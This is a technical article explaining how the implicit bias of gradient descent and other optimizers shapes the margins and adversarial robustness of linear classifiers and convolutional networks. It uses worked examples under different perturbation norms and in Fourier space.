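# How gradient training can produce non-robust neural networks: implicit bias and simplicity bias

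## Background: which of many fitting solutions does training choose?

A neural network classifier is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, that takes an input such as an image and returns a score for each class. Training usually sets the parameters by gradient descent, which starts from random values and moves them step by step in the direction that most reduces a loss. The loss is large when the network scores the training examples wrongly and near zero when it scores them correctly by a wide margin. Networks trained this way often label new images very accurately, but they are also fragile. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) showed that adding perturbations people hardly notice can make networks misclassify images, and that the same perturbation can also cause errors in a second network trained on a different part of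 the data. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) stressed that networks give these wrong answers with high confidence.

The training method may be one source of the fragility. A large network can fit the same data in many ways, some robust and some not, and gradient descent may tend towards the fragile ones.

### Measuring fragility

An adversarial perturbation is a small change δ to an input x that changes the predicted class. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) repeats the standard example of two pictures of a panda that look identical to people but receive different labels from the network.

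Whether a change to an input is small depends on the norm used to measure it. The sup-norm (ℓ∞) is the largest absolute change to any coordinate, the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, and the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 coordinates. Shifting every coordinate by 0.01 produces a change with sup-norm 0.01, ℓ2 norm about 0.55 and ℓ1 norm about 31. Changing only one coordinate, by 0.55, gives about the same ℓ2 norm but a sup-norm 55 times as large.

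The robust radius at an input is the size, in a stated norm, of the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction. A linear classifier predicts the sign of w·x, and a perturbation of size ε can change this score by at most ε times the dual norm of w. *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (Faghri, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) defines the dual norm as the largest value of |w·δ| over all δ of size at most 1. The robust radius is therefore |w·x| divided by the dual norm of w. The ℓ2 norm is its own dual, while ℓ1 is dual to ℓ∞, so for ℓ∞ attacks, which can alter every pixel slightly, the dual norm is the sum of the absolute weights.

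The choice of points at which to measure the radius also matters. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, take the smallest radius over the training points. This suits theory because theorems about training usually describe what happens at those points. But users care about new inputs, and a network whose boundary is far from its training images may still have a boundary close to other images of the same kind. Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, describe the restriction to training points as a limitation of earlier proofs and use test points instead.

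### Many perfect fits

A network with more parameters than training examples resembles a system with more unknowns than equations, in that many solutions can fit the data. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, showed that such a network can fit even random labels. They trained an Inception network with about 1.6 million parameters on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes. With the true labels, and without data augmentation or weight decay, it reached 100% accuracy on the training set and 85.75% on the test set. When they replaced all the labels with random ones, the same network again reached 100% on the training set but only 9.78% on the test set, about what guessing gives.

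Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2n+d parameters can produce any labelling of n distinct points in d dimensions. Their construction uses d weights to project every input onto a line and places n thresholds on it, one just below each projected point. Each hidden neuron outputs zero for all the points before its threshold, so the n output weights can set the labels one at a time without changing earlier ones. The construction does not ensure that the decision boundary stays away from the data.

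Fitting the training data perfectly determines very little else about a network. Explicit penalties on the parameters do not account for the rest, since the Inception network did nearly as well without them. A decade later, *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still starts from the puzzle that trained networks generalise even though the class of functions they can learn is not simple.

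Solutions that fit the training data equally well can also differ in robustness. Suppose the training set has a positive example at (1, 0) and a negative one at (−1, 0), and a linear classifier predicts the sign of w·x. Any w less than 90 degrees from the direction (1, 0) classifies both examples correctly. If w points along (1, 0), each example is at distance 1 from the decision boundary. If w is tilted 89 degrees from that direction, the distance is 0.017.

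Gradient descent finds the robust classifier here, even though nothing in the training objective requires robustness. Both examples push w only along the first axis. The first coordinate of w grows without limit while the second keeps its starting value, so the direction of w approaches that axis.

### Implicit bias and simplicity bias

The implicit bias of a training method is its tendency, without explicit instruction, to select certain solutions among all those that fit the data. *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias* (2014) made an early case for the idea, with experiments indicating that something other than network size controls what a network learns. According to Vardi's *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022), most later work used implicit bias to explain good generalisation. Vardi suggests that the tendency to learn non-robust networks, even where robust ones exist,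 may be another consequence of implicit bias.

Simplicity bias is the tendency of trained networks to rely on the simplest predictive features and ignore more complex ones. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, illustrate it with pictures of white swans and bears. A nearly linear rule based on colour separates most of the pictures but fails on polar bears, while a rule based on shape almost always works but is more complicated. They measure a feature's complexity by the minimum number of linear pieces a decision boundary needs to reach the best accuracy possible with that feature alone. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, instead define a network as showing the bias if its output depends almost entirely on a low-dimensional projection of the input, even though a second network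 could learn to classify accurately from what the projection leaves out.

Implicit bias and simplicity bias are different ideas that are easily confused. A statement about implicit bias describes the path or limit of the parameters under a particular training method, and need not mention features. Simplicity bias is observed in a trained network. One can check for it by scrambling a feature and seeing whether the predictions change, but this does not show what caused it. Sometimes implicit bias explains simplicity bias. Morwani and colleagues, for example, derive simplicity bias from a margin-maximising limit in very wide networks with one hidden layer. But a network might equally use a simple feature because it learned that feature first and training then stopped, and a theorem about the limit would not explain this.

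### Where gradient descent ends up: linear classifiers

Much of the later argument relies on two theorems. The first concerns linear classifiers on separable data, meaning training data that some linear classifier labels without error. With labels yᵢ of +1 or −1, the data are separable if some weight vector w makes yᵢ w·xᵢ positive for every example xᵢ. The usual loss is the logistic loss, the sum over examples of log(1 + exp(−yᵢ w·xᵢ)). It is positive for every finite w and approaches zero only as w grows, so training never reaches a minimum. The length of w goes to infinity, but predictions depend only on its direction, so we need to know where that direction goes.

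*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) shows that for any linearly separable dataset, any starting point and a small enough constant step size, the direction of the weight vector w converges to that of the shortest vector satisfying yᵢ w·xᵢ ≥ 1 for every i. This vector is the ℓ2 max-margin classifier, also known as the hard-margin support vector machine. The margin is the smallest correct-class score over the training points, divided by the ℓ2 norm of w.

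This happens because the loss has an exponential tail. An example with score 10 contributes to the gradient in proportion to e⁻¹⁰, and one with score 20 in proportion to e⁻²⁰. As all the scores grow, only the examples with the lowest scores still move the weights, and w becomes a positive combination of those examples, as the optimality condition of the max-margin problem requires.

The convergence is very slow. Soudry and colleagues show that the loss falls like 1/t after t steps, while the gap to the largest margin shrinks only like 1/log t. In the two-point example, if the second coordinate of w starts at 1 and training uses the exponential loss with infinitely small steps, the first coordinate grows like log(2t), and the tilt falls below three degrees only at about t = 97 million.

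The theorem is good news for ℓ2 robustness because, by the formula for the robust radius, the linear classifier with the largest ℓ2 margin also has the largest minimum ℓ2 radius over the training points. (With an intercept, the limit changes slightly because gradient descent effectively penalises the intercept too.) Shah and colleagues point out that this is hard to reconcile with the brittleness of real networks. One explanation is that the guarantee covers only Euclidean perturbations, and Faghri and colleagues show that steepest descent in other norms protects against other attacks. Another is that the theorem applies to linear classifiers, and real networks are not linear.

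### Where gradient flow ends up: homogeneous networks

The second theorem covers homogeneous networks. Multiplying all the parameters of such a network by a positive number a multiplies its output by a^L, where the fixed power L is called the order of the network. For example, a three-layer network with no bias terms and ReLU activations, which pass positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero, has order 3, so doubling every parameter multiplies its output by 2³ = 8. Bias terms in the first hidden layer preserve this property, but skip connections and bias terms in later layers break it.

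For a network with parameters θ and output f(θ; x), we can define the margin as the smallest value of yᵢ f(θ; xᵢ) over the training points, divided by ‖θ‖ᴸ. The division is necessary because scaling up the parameters raises every score without changing any prediction.

The theorem is about gradient flow, which is gradient descent in the limit of infinitely small steps. Suppose the loss is logistic or exponential and at some moment falls low enough to guarantee that every training example has the right label. Then the loss goes to zero, the norm of θ goes to infinity, and the direction of θ converges to that of a KKT point of this problem:

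minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢ f(θ; xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example i.

Minimizing the size of the parameters while requiring every example to score at least 1 is equivalent to maximizing the margin. Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, proved that any direction the parameters keep returning arbitrarily close to is the direction of a KKT point of this problem. They also proved that a smoothed version of the margin never decreases once the network has fitted its data. They left open whether the direction converges, since for some functions it can circle forever. Ji and Telgarsky (2020), in *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning*, proved that it does converge for networks built from standard homogeneous layers.

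A KKT point (after Karush, Kuhn and Tucker) satisfies the first-order conditions for an optimum. In this problem, every example must score at least 1, and θ must equal a weighted sum of the vectors yᵢ ∇f(θ; xᵢ), where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the parameters. The weights λᵢ must be non-negative, and must be zero for every example scoring more than 1. For a linear classifier, only the best solution meets these conditions, but for a network, a KKT point may not even be a local optimum, just as a function can have zero slope at a point that isn't a minimum.

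*Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (Cai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) extends the theorem to nearly homogeneous networks, including some with skip connections. Under further technical conditions, the extension also covers gradient descent with finite steps. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) studies other optimizers, for which the margin involves other norms.

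### Parameter space and input space

A network's decision boundary can lie close to its training points, even though a linear classifier's ends up far from them. The theorem's problem is to minimize the norm of the parameters while keeping the network's output at 1 or more on positive training points and at −1 or less on negative ones. The distance from each training point to the boundary, where the output is zero, does not appear in this problem. A network with a small norm may therefore have an output that changes steeply and crosses zero near every training point.

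For a linear classifier the difference disappears, because the norm of the weights is also the steepness of the slope. With one extra layer, the two can differ. Take inputs with 100 coordinates and the network f(x) = Σ uⱼvⱼxⱼ, which computes a linear function whose effective weights are the products uⱼvⱼ. The positive example is (1.01, 1, 1, …, 1) and the negative example is its mirror image. Let θ contain all the uⱼ and vⱼ. Setting uⱼ and vⱼ both to √c gives an effective weight of size c with the smallest possible contribution to ½‖θ‖², which is exactly c. Minimizing ½‖θ‖² therefore means minimizing the sum of the absolute effective weights, and the solution that does this puts all the weight on the first coordinate, where the input is 1% larger. A Euclidean perturbation of size 1.01 then reaches the boundary. Spreading the weight evenly over all 100 coordinates increases ½‖θ‖² by about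 1% and the distance to the boundary to about 10.

The example also shows that a KKT point of the margin problem need not be even locally optimal. One such point sets the first coordinate's parameters to zero and spreads the weight over the other 99. Its robust radius is about 9.9, far larger than that of the optimal solution.

The two kinds of margin need not conflict. Lyu and Li note that dividing the margin by a Lipschitz constant, a bound on how fast the output changes as the input moves, gives a lower bound on the ℓ2 distance to the boundary. In their experiments, longer training noticeably improved ℓ2 robustness on both training and test images. Smorodinsky and colleagues study a network with two hidden neurons and two training points, at −1 and 1 on a line, where the limit puts the boundary exactly halfway between the points. Gradient descent approaches this limit, but from almost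 every starting point the remaining error shrinks only like 1/log t. The theorem for homogeneous networks allows the two margins to agree or conflict, depending on the data and the architecture.

### When is training to blame?

A network's fragility alone is not evidence that gradient descent caused it. To attribute the fragility to training, we have to show that a robust solution exists for the data, that the network could represent it, and that training still does not find it.

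Whether a robust classifier exists depends partly on the data. If two examples with opposite labels are a distance s apart, no classifier can have a robust radius above s/2 at both of them. Frei and colleagues therefore study well-separated clusters, where any non-robustness must have another cause. The network being trained must also be able to represent a robust classifier with its architecture and width. A linear classifier cannot learn a curved boundary however long it trains, so if robustness requires one, the failure comes from the choice of model rather than from training.

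Proving that training misses the robust solution is difficult. Several proofs show that networks with random weights have small adversarial perturbations, but *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) points out that trained networks do not have random weights. Its own proof concerns the KKT points that training approaches, and it meets all three conditions for certain two-layer networks.

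A correct theorem about the limit of training can be a poor guide to training of realistic length. If all the parameters in the 100-coordinate example start out equal and positive, gradient flow tends to the fragile solution, but the ratio of the first effective weight to each of the others grows only in proportion to (log t)^0.01, where t is the training time. The first weight would be twice as large as each of the others only when log t reached the order of 2¹⁰⁰. Any network that could be trained this way in practice would still be close to the robust, evenly spread solution.

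## A linear classifier trained for Euclidean distance and attacked pixel by pixel

On separable data, gradient descent gives a linear classifier the largest possible ℓ2 margin, which protects it against perturbations of small Euclidean length. But when an attacker can change every pixel slightly, the sup-norm is the relevant measure of perturbation size, and the same classifier can be much less robust than the best linear classifier. Linear classifiers are simple enough that we can calculate this gap and determine which training method would have done better.

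### The robust radius in a few lines

Suppose the classifier predicts the sign of w·x + b and correctly classifies an input x with label y (+1 or −1). Its score for the correct class, s = y(w·x + b), is then positive. A perturbation δ changes the score to s + y w·δ. By the definition of the dual norm, the largest value of |w·δ| over perturbations of size at most ε is ε‖w‖*. Reversing δ flips the sign of w·δ, so an attacker limited to these perturbations can lower the score to s − ε‖w‖* and no further. The score reaches zero when ε = s/‖w‖*, which is the formula for the robust radius given earlier.

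The best attack depends on the norm. With an ℓ2 budget of ε, the attacker moves the input directly against w, and the score falls by ε times the Euclidean length of w. With a sup-norm budget, the attacker can shift every coordinate by ε in the harmful direction, and the score falls by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. With an ℓ1 budget, which limits the total change, the attacker changes only the coordinate with the largest absolute weight. For a given score, spreading the weight over many coordinates therefore helps against ℓ1 attacks, while concentrating it on a few can help against sup-norm attacks.

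### Most robust, largest margin, smallest norm

Consider three ways to choose a linear classifier for separable data:

1. make the smallest robust radius over the training points as large as possible;
2. make the margin, measured with the dual norm of the weights, as large as possible;
3. make the dual norm of the weights as small as possible while every training point scores at least 1.

All three problems lead to the same classifier, or the same set of classifiers if there are ties. Faghri and colleagues take this result from *Robust Optimization* (2009), a textbook by Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski, and prove it for general norms. The first two problems are the same because the smallest robust radius is the lowest score divided by ‖w‖*, which is the margin. The third is equivalent because multiplying w and b by a positive number changes neither the predictions nor the radius, so we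 can rescale any separating classifier until its lowest score is 1. Its smallest radius is then 1/‖w‖*, and maximizing this radius is the same as minimizing ‖w‖*.

The equivalence holds only when the norms match. The classifier with the smallest ℓ2 norm is the most robust to ℓ2 attacks, but the most robust to sup-norm attacks is the one with the smallest ℓ1 norm. A large ℓ2 radius still gives some protection against sup-norm attacks, because a perturbation that changes each of d coordinates by at most ε has Euclidean length at most ε√d. An ℓ2 radius of r therefore guarantees a sup-norm radius of at least r/√d. For a colour image with 3,072 coordinates, this guaranteed radius is less than 2% of r.

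### An example with 10,001 coordinates

Let u be a vector with one coordinate equal to 1 and 10,000 coordinates equal to 0.02. Every positive training example is u and every negative one is −u. The squares of u's coordinates sum to 5, and the coordinates sum to 201.

If w starts at zero, every gradient step is a multiple of u, so w stays proportional to u. With w = u, the score of each example is 5, and the ℓ2 radius is 5/√5, or about 2.24. No classifier of any kind can have a larger radius at both points, because u and −u are twice that distance apart.

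The sup-norm radius of the same classifier is 5/201, or about 0.025. The attack on u lowers every coordinate by this amount. The first coordinate barely changes, from 1 to 0.975, but each of the others goes from 0.02 to about −0.005. These 10,000 slightly negative coordinates cancel the first one's contribution to the score, which drops to zero. The perturbation has a Euclidean length of about 2.49, which is more than 2.24, so the attack does not contradict the ℓ2 guarantee.

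Suppose instead that the classifier puts all its weight on the first coordinate. The score and the sum of the absolute weights are then both 1, so the sup-norm radius is 1, about 40 times as large as before. This is also the largest sup-norm radius any classifier can achieve, since u and −u differ by at most 2 in any coordinate. However, the ℓ2 radius falls from 2.24 to 1.

Gradient descent gives each coordinate a weight in proportion to its size. The 10,000 small coordinates supply 4 of the 5 points of score, but they also account for 200 of the 201 units in the sum of absolute weights. The added score is worth the added weight against a Euclidean attacker, who has to divide a limited total change among thousands of coordinates, but a sup-norm attacker can change every coordinate by the full amount allowed.

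The fragility in this example comes from training, because a robust linear classifier exists but gradient descent does not find it. The ratio between the best sup-norm radius and the one gradient descent achieves depends on the data. If all the coordinates of u were equal, w proportional to u would be optimal in both norms. For data of the form ±u, the ratio is largest when one coordinate is 1 and the N others are close to 1/√N, and it is then about √N/2. With 10,000 small coordinates, the ratio is about 50, so the example is close to the worst case. With 3,072 total coordinates, the largest possible ratio is about 28.

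### Steepest descent and its limit

Gradient descent is one member of a family called steepest descent. To take a step, a method in this family first picks the vector v that minimizes

∇L(w)·v + ½‖v‖²,

where L is the loss, and then adds a multiple of v to w. The first term is the change in the loss that the gradient predicts, and the second is a charge for the length of the step in the chosen norm.

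In the ℓ2 norm the best v is −∇L(w), which gives gradient descent. In the ℓ1 norm the best v changes only the weight with the largest partial derivative, which gives coordinate descent. In the sup-norm the best v changes every weight by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of its partial derivative, which gives sign descent.

In *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry*, Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018) proved that when these methods train a linear classifier on any separable dataset, using the exponential loss and step sizes below a certain bound, the lowest score divided by ‖w‖ converges to the largest value that any linear classifier can achieve. This holds for any norm and any starting point. If only one direction achieves that value, the direction of w converges to it.

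The proof is short if we let the steps become infinitely small. Write sᵢ for the score of example i, so L is the sum of e^(−sᵢ). Let γ be the largest achievable margin, and let v be a classifier of norm 1 that achieves it.

- Minus the gradient is the sum of the vectors e^(−sᵢ) yᵢxᵢ. Each yᵢ v·xᵢ is at least γ, so the product of v with minus the gradient is at least γL. Since v has norm 1, this product is at most ‖∇L‖*. Hence ‖∇L‖* ≥ γL.
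- During training, log L falls at the rate ‖∇L‖*²/L, which is at least γ‖∇L‖*. The norm of w grows at a rate of at most ‖∇L‖*. So each unit of growth in ‖w‖ lowers log L by at least γ.
- An example with score s contributes e^(−s) to the loss, so the lowest score is at least −log L. It is therefore at least γ‖w‖ minus a constant.

Because ‖w‖ grows without limit, dividing by it sends the constant term to zero and leaves a margin of γ. *The Implicit Bias of Steepest Descent with Mini-batch Stochastic Gradient* (2026) uses a similar lower bound on the gradient for multiclass problems, and *Flavors of Margin* (2024) extends the theory to homogeneous networks.

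Coordinate descent on the exponential loss is equivalent to AdaBoost, an algorithm that combines many weak classifiers into a strong one, with each coordinate holding the output of one weak classifier. Earlier work had already shown that AdaBoost with small steps reaches the largest ℓ1 margin. The limit on step size matters because, as Gunasekar and colleagues note, coordinate descent that always takes the step with the lowest resulting loss can take unboundedly long steps and end up in a different direction.

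The effect of the early steps also depends on the loss function. With a squared loss, w converges to a finite point that depends on those steps. Gunasekar and colleagues give an example with two training points in three dimensions, where the solution found by steepest descent in the ℓ4/3 norm depends on the step size. Even with infinitely small steps, it is not the solution with the smallest norm. With the exponential loss, w grows forever, and the early steps stop affecting the direction it converges to. AdaGrad, which rescales each coordinate by its past gradients, is an exception. Its scaling factors settle at finite values, so the limit direction can depend on the starting point even with the exponential loss.

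### Which method resists which attack

Steepest descent in a given norm makes that norm of the weights small relative to the scores. The most robust classifier is the one with the smallest dual norm. So each method is optimal against attacks measured in the dual of its own norm, as Faghri and colleagues conclude. Gradient descent is optimal against ℓ2 attacks, coordinate descent against sup-norm attacks and sign descent against ℓ1 attacks. In the 10,001-coordinate example, with w starting at zero, the radii are:

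| Training method | Weights it finds | ℓ2 radius | Sup-norm radius | ℓ1 radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | proportional to u | 2.24 | 0.025 | 5 |
| Coordinate descent | first coordinate only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sign descent | all equal | 2.01 | 0.020 | 201 |

In the table, sign descent has the smallest sup-norm radius of the three, about a fifth below that of gradient descent, so it is not the remedy for sup-norm attacks. It is steepest descent in the sup-norm, and the strongest sup-norm attack on a linear classifier also follows the sign of a gradient, but the attack changes the input rather than the weights. Sign descent moves all the weights equally, which spreads them as evenly as it can, and a pixel-by-pixel attacker exploits evenly spread weights.

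Papers also name margins inconsistently. In *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification*, Fan and Szepesvári (2026) use "max-norm margin" for the lowest score divided by the largest absolute weight, and a classifier that maximizes it is optimal against ℓ1 attacks. (Adam is a popular optimizer whose steps resemble sign descent at first and gradient descent much later.) In *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization*, Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues (2024) name the margin after the attack instead, so their "ℓ∞-margin" is the lowest score divided by the sum of the absolute weights.

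Adding a penalty λ‖w‖ to the loss can also change the norm, without changing the optimizer. As λ goes to zero, the minimizer of the penalized loss converges in direction to a classifier with the largest margin in that norm, so a very small ℓ1 penalty also leads to the classifier that best resists sup-norm attacks. Adversarial training changes the limit too. On a two-point dataset from *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026), gradient descent converges in direction to (1, 0) with adversarial training and to (2, 1) with standard training.

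The architecture can have the same effect. The margin problem for the network f(x) = Σ uⱼvⱼxⱼ discussed above favours a small ℓ1 norm of the effective weights, so the solution that was fragile to Euclidean attacks is optimal against sup-norm attacks. In linear convolutional networks, the relevant norm applies to the frequency components of the effective weights instead of their values at each pixel.

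### Experiments on synthetic data

Faghri and colleagues tested the pairing on random data. They drew 100-dimensional inputs from a standard normal distribution and labelled them with a random linear rule. They varied the number of training points from 100 down to about three, so the ratio of dimensions to points ranged from 1 to 32. They trained linear classifiers with each of the three methods for 10,000 steps, tuning each method's settings separately. Then they attacked the training points with perturbations of increasing size and recorded the largest size that caused no errors.

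Each method did best against the attack predicted by the theory, as did the matching explicit penalty. The gaps between methods grew with the ratio of dimensions to data points, which makes sense because fewer points leave more separating directions to choose from. With a single training point of this kind, a direct calculation gives sup-norm radii of about 2.7 for coordinate descent, 1.25 for gradient descent and 0.8 for sign descent.

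Those gaps are much smaller than the factor of 40 in the constructed example, because normally distributed coordinates do not divide into one strong coordinate and thousands of weak ones. The experiment confirms the theorem under favorable conditions, but it does not measure how large the gap would be for images, whose coordinates have different sizes and correlations.

Coordinate descent also fell slightly short of the optimum that Faghri and colleagues computed with a convex solver. They attribute the gap to the limited number of steps, and observe that coordinate descent converges more slowly than gradient descent.

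### Separability and training time

The theorem requires separable data. If no linear classifier fits the training set, the loss can have a minimum at a finite w. Training then converges to that minimum, and the margin no longer determines the result. When there are more coordinates than examples, as in the experiments above, the data are almost always separable. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 coordinates each, so separability isn't guaranteed.

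Training must also run for a very long time. For gradient descent, Soudry and colleagues show that after t steps

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t),

where ŵ is the max-margin vector and the remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost every dataset. This is the source of the 1/log t rate mentioned earlier, at which halving the error means squaring the number of steps. A run of 10,000 steps would have to become one of 100 million.

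In the 10,001-coordinate example, all three methods reach their final direction at the first step because the weights start at zero. Suppose instead that each weight starts at a random value with a standard deviation of 0.01, a typical small initialization. The absolute values of the 10,000 small weights then add up to about 80. Coordinate descent never changes these weights and only increases the first one, which grows like log t and reaches about 14 at time t = 1,000,000 (with infinitely small steps and the exponential loss averaged over the examples). The sup-norm radius is then 14/(14 + 80), or about 0.15, which is six times what gradient descent achieves from the same start but far below the limit of 1. Reaching 0.5 would take a training time of more than 10³⁴.

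The choice of optimizer matters in practice, but the starting weights, which do not appear in the theorem about the limit, can matter just as much. Starting the weights at zero removes this problem for a linear classifier.

Soudry and colleagues saw a similarly slow drift in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, although their theorem does not cover such networks. Between epochs 400 and 4,000 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), the training loss fell from 0.002 to 0.00003, while the norm of the last layer's weights rose only from 20.3 to 27.5. The validation error dropped from 9.1% to 8.9%, but the validation loss rose from 0.77 to 1.18. Growing weights would have this effect, because the loss on examples that the network still gets wrong increases as all the scores grow.

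Smorodinsky and colleagues describe two faster methods for linear classifiers. One adjusts the step size to the current loss, which shrinks the margin gap in proportion to 1/t, and the other repeatedly rescales the weights, which closes the gap exponentially fast. Both are designed to maximize the ℓ2 margin, so in the example above they would only reach the classifier with a sup-norm radius of 0.025 sooner.

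### New inputs

All these guarantees apply only to training points. Suppose a new positive example in the 10,001-coordinate problem has a first coordinate of −1 instead of 1, perhaps because of a faulty sensor, while the other coordinates keep their usual values. The classifier that uses only the first coordinate misclassifies it, but the one from gradient descent gives it a score of 4 − 1 = 3 and classifies it correctly.

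Tsilivis and colleagues examined when a small ℓ1 norm helps on new inputs under sup-norm attack. They assume that some true weight vector labels every input correctly, along with everything within sup-norm distance ε of it. For classifiers with the largest robust margin on m training points, they derive upper bounds on the error under attack. Apart from a term that both bounds share, the two are

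- for the ℓ1 norm: (A√(2 log 2d) + ε) × (ℓ1 norm of the true weights) / 2√m,
- for the ℓ2 norm: (B + ε√d) × (ℓ2 norm of the true weights) / 2√m,

where A is the largest coordinate of any training input and B is the largest Euclidean length of one.

Suppose d = 512 and every nonzero entry of the weights and inputs is 1. The bounds given here are before division by 2√m. If the true rule uses only four coordinates and the inputs are nonzero in all 512, the ℓ1 bound is about 15 + 4ε and the ℓ2 bound is about 45 + 45ε. The ℓ1 norm is better, and its advantage grows with the strength of the attack. If the true rule uses all 512 coordinates and each input has only four nonzero ones, the ℓ1 bound is about 1,900 + 512ε and the ℓ2 bound is about 45 + 512ε, so the ℓ2 norm is better at any attack strength.

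A smaller upper bound on the error does not prove that the error is smaller, and the larger bounds here are uninformative unless m is very large. But simulations by Tsilivis and colleagues, with training on perturbed examples, suggest the same conclusion. When the true rule was dense and the inputs were sparse, coordinate descent did not outperform gradient descent, even under sup-norm attack.

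## Convolutional networks and perturbations measured by frequency

A linear network with several layers computes w·x for some effective weight vector w, but the structure of the layers affects which w gradient descent finds. A convolutional layer slides a pattern of weights, called a filter, across an image and computes a weighted sum of the pixels under it at each position. When every layer of a convolutional network is linear, gradient descent tends to find effective weights made of a few waves. The resulting classifier is very robust to perturbations measured by frequency, but it can be fragile to perturbations that change every pixel slightly.

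### The discrete Fourier transform

Take a row of d pixels with values x[0], …, x[d−1]. Any such row is a sum of waves that complete a whole number of cycles (0, 1, 2 and so on) across the row. The discrete Fourier transform calculates how much of each wave the row contains:

x̂[k] = (1/√d) Σₚ x[p] e^(−2πikp/d)

Each x̂[k] is a complex number called a Fourier coefficient. Its magnitude gives the strength of the wave with k cycles, and its angle, or phase, gives the position of the peaks. The coefficient for k = 0 is the sum of the pixels divided by √d, so it measures overall brightness. The coefficients for k and d−k describe the same wave, so the fastest wave has d/2 cycles and alternates between light and dark from one pixel to the next.

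With four pixels, the constant row (1, 1, 1, 1) has coefficients (2, 0, 0, 0), and the alternating row (1, −1, 1, −1) has coefficients (0, 0, 2, 0). A single bright pixel, (1, 0, 0, 0), has coefficients (½, ½, ½, ½), so it contains every frequency equally. The transform preserves Euclidean lengths and inner products, so we can calculate the score w·x from the coefficients of w and x instead of their pixels. The same is true for images, except that the waves run in two dimensions.

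### Why convolution favours a few frequencies

In a circular convolution, a filter that runs off one end of the row continues at the other end, so the output is a weighted sum of shifted copies of the input. Shifting a wave by m pixels changes only its phase, multiplying it by e^(2πikm/d). A weighted sum of shifted copies of a wave is therefore the same wave multiplied by a single number, which is the filter's Fourier coefficient at that frequency with its phase reversed. So a convolution multiplies each Fourier coefficient of the input by a number, without mixing frequencies.

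In a network with one convolutional layer, whose filter w₁ is as wide as the input, followed by an output layer with weights w₂, the effective weights satisfy ŵ[k] = ŵ₁[k]ŵ₂[k]. This has the same form as the network Σ uⱼvⱼxⱼ from earlier, with frequencies in place of pixels. By the same calculation, the smallest possible ½‖θ‖² for given effective weights is the sum of the magnitudes |ŵ[k]|, which is the ℓ1 norm of the Fourier coefficients.

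Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018) proved in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Linear Convolutional Networks* that gradient descent with the exponential loss converges in direction to the w that minimizes this norm while scoring at least 1 on every training example. The theorem covers almost all separable datasets and starting points, but it assumes that the loss goes to zero and the weights, gradients and phases converge. For fully connected linear networks of any depth, they proved under similar assumptions that the limit is the ℓ2 max-margin classifier. Both kinds of network can represent every linear function, so the difference comes from how gradient descent acts on their parameters.

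In a network with L layers, each coefficient ŵ[k] is a product of L factors. For a coefficient of magnitude c, the sum of the squared factors is smallest when every factor has magnitude c^(1/L), and it then equals L·c^(2/L). Training therefore favours a small value of Σ|ŵ[k]|^(2/L), which is equivalent to a small 2/L quasi-norm (for L above 2 it breaks the triangle inequality, so it is not a true norm). Greater depth strengthens the preference for few frequencies. For example, one solution might use a single wave, with two coefficients of magnitude 1, and another might use four waves, with eight coefficients of magnitude 0.2. In a two-layer network the sums are 2 and 1.6, so training favours the four-wave solution. In a four-layer network the sums are taken over the square roots of the magnitudes and are 2 and about 3.6, so training favours the single wave.

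When L exceeds 2, the minimization problem is no longer convex, and Gunasekar and colleagues prove convergence only to a first-order stationary point. The conditions for such a point don't restrict frequencies whose coefficient is zero, so a solution can satisfy them even if it gives a very useful frequency a coefficient of zero.

In *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks*, Bartolomaeus and Rauhut (2026) study networks that multiply each coordinate separately, as a linear convolutional network does with frequencies. Earlier work had shown that gradient flow starting from small weights leads to nearly sparse solutions. Bartolomaeus and Rauhut extend this result to ordinary and stochastic gradient descent on networks of any depth, and quantify how the step size affects the bias.

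The calculation above requires that a filter's magnitude can be set independently at each frequency. This isn't possible with a narrow filter, and practical filters are often only three pixels wide. *The Riemannian Geometry Associated to Gradient Flows of Linear Convolutional Networks* (2025) shows that convolutional structure can constrain a network so much that almost every overall filter comes from only one set of layer filters, apart from rescaling.

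### The same classifier in three norms

A perturbation δ changes the score by at most the largest |δ̂[k]| times the ℓ1 norm of ŵ, by the definition of the Fourier transform, and some perturbation achieves this bound. The dual of the Fourier ℓ1 norm is therefore the Fourier sup-norm, the magnitude of the largest Fourier coefficient. Faghri and colleagues conclude that, under the theorem's conditions, a two-layer linear convolutional network trained by gradient descent is maximally robust to perturbations measured in this norm.

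This also gives some protection against changes to a few pixels. A change of size a to one pixel has coefficients of magnitude only a/√d, so if the Fourier radius is r, an attacker who can alter only one pixel must change it by at least r√d. But a wave of height a has two coefficients of magnitude a√d/2, so it can exceed the Fourier radius even when it changes each pixel very little.

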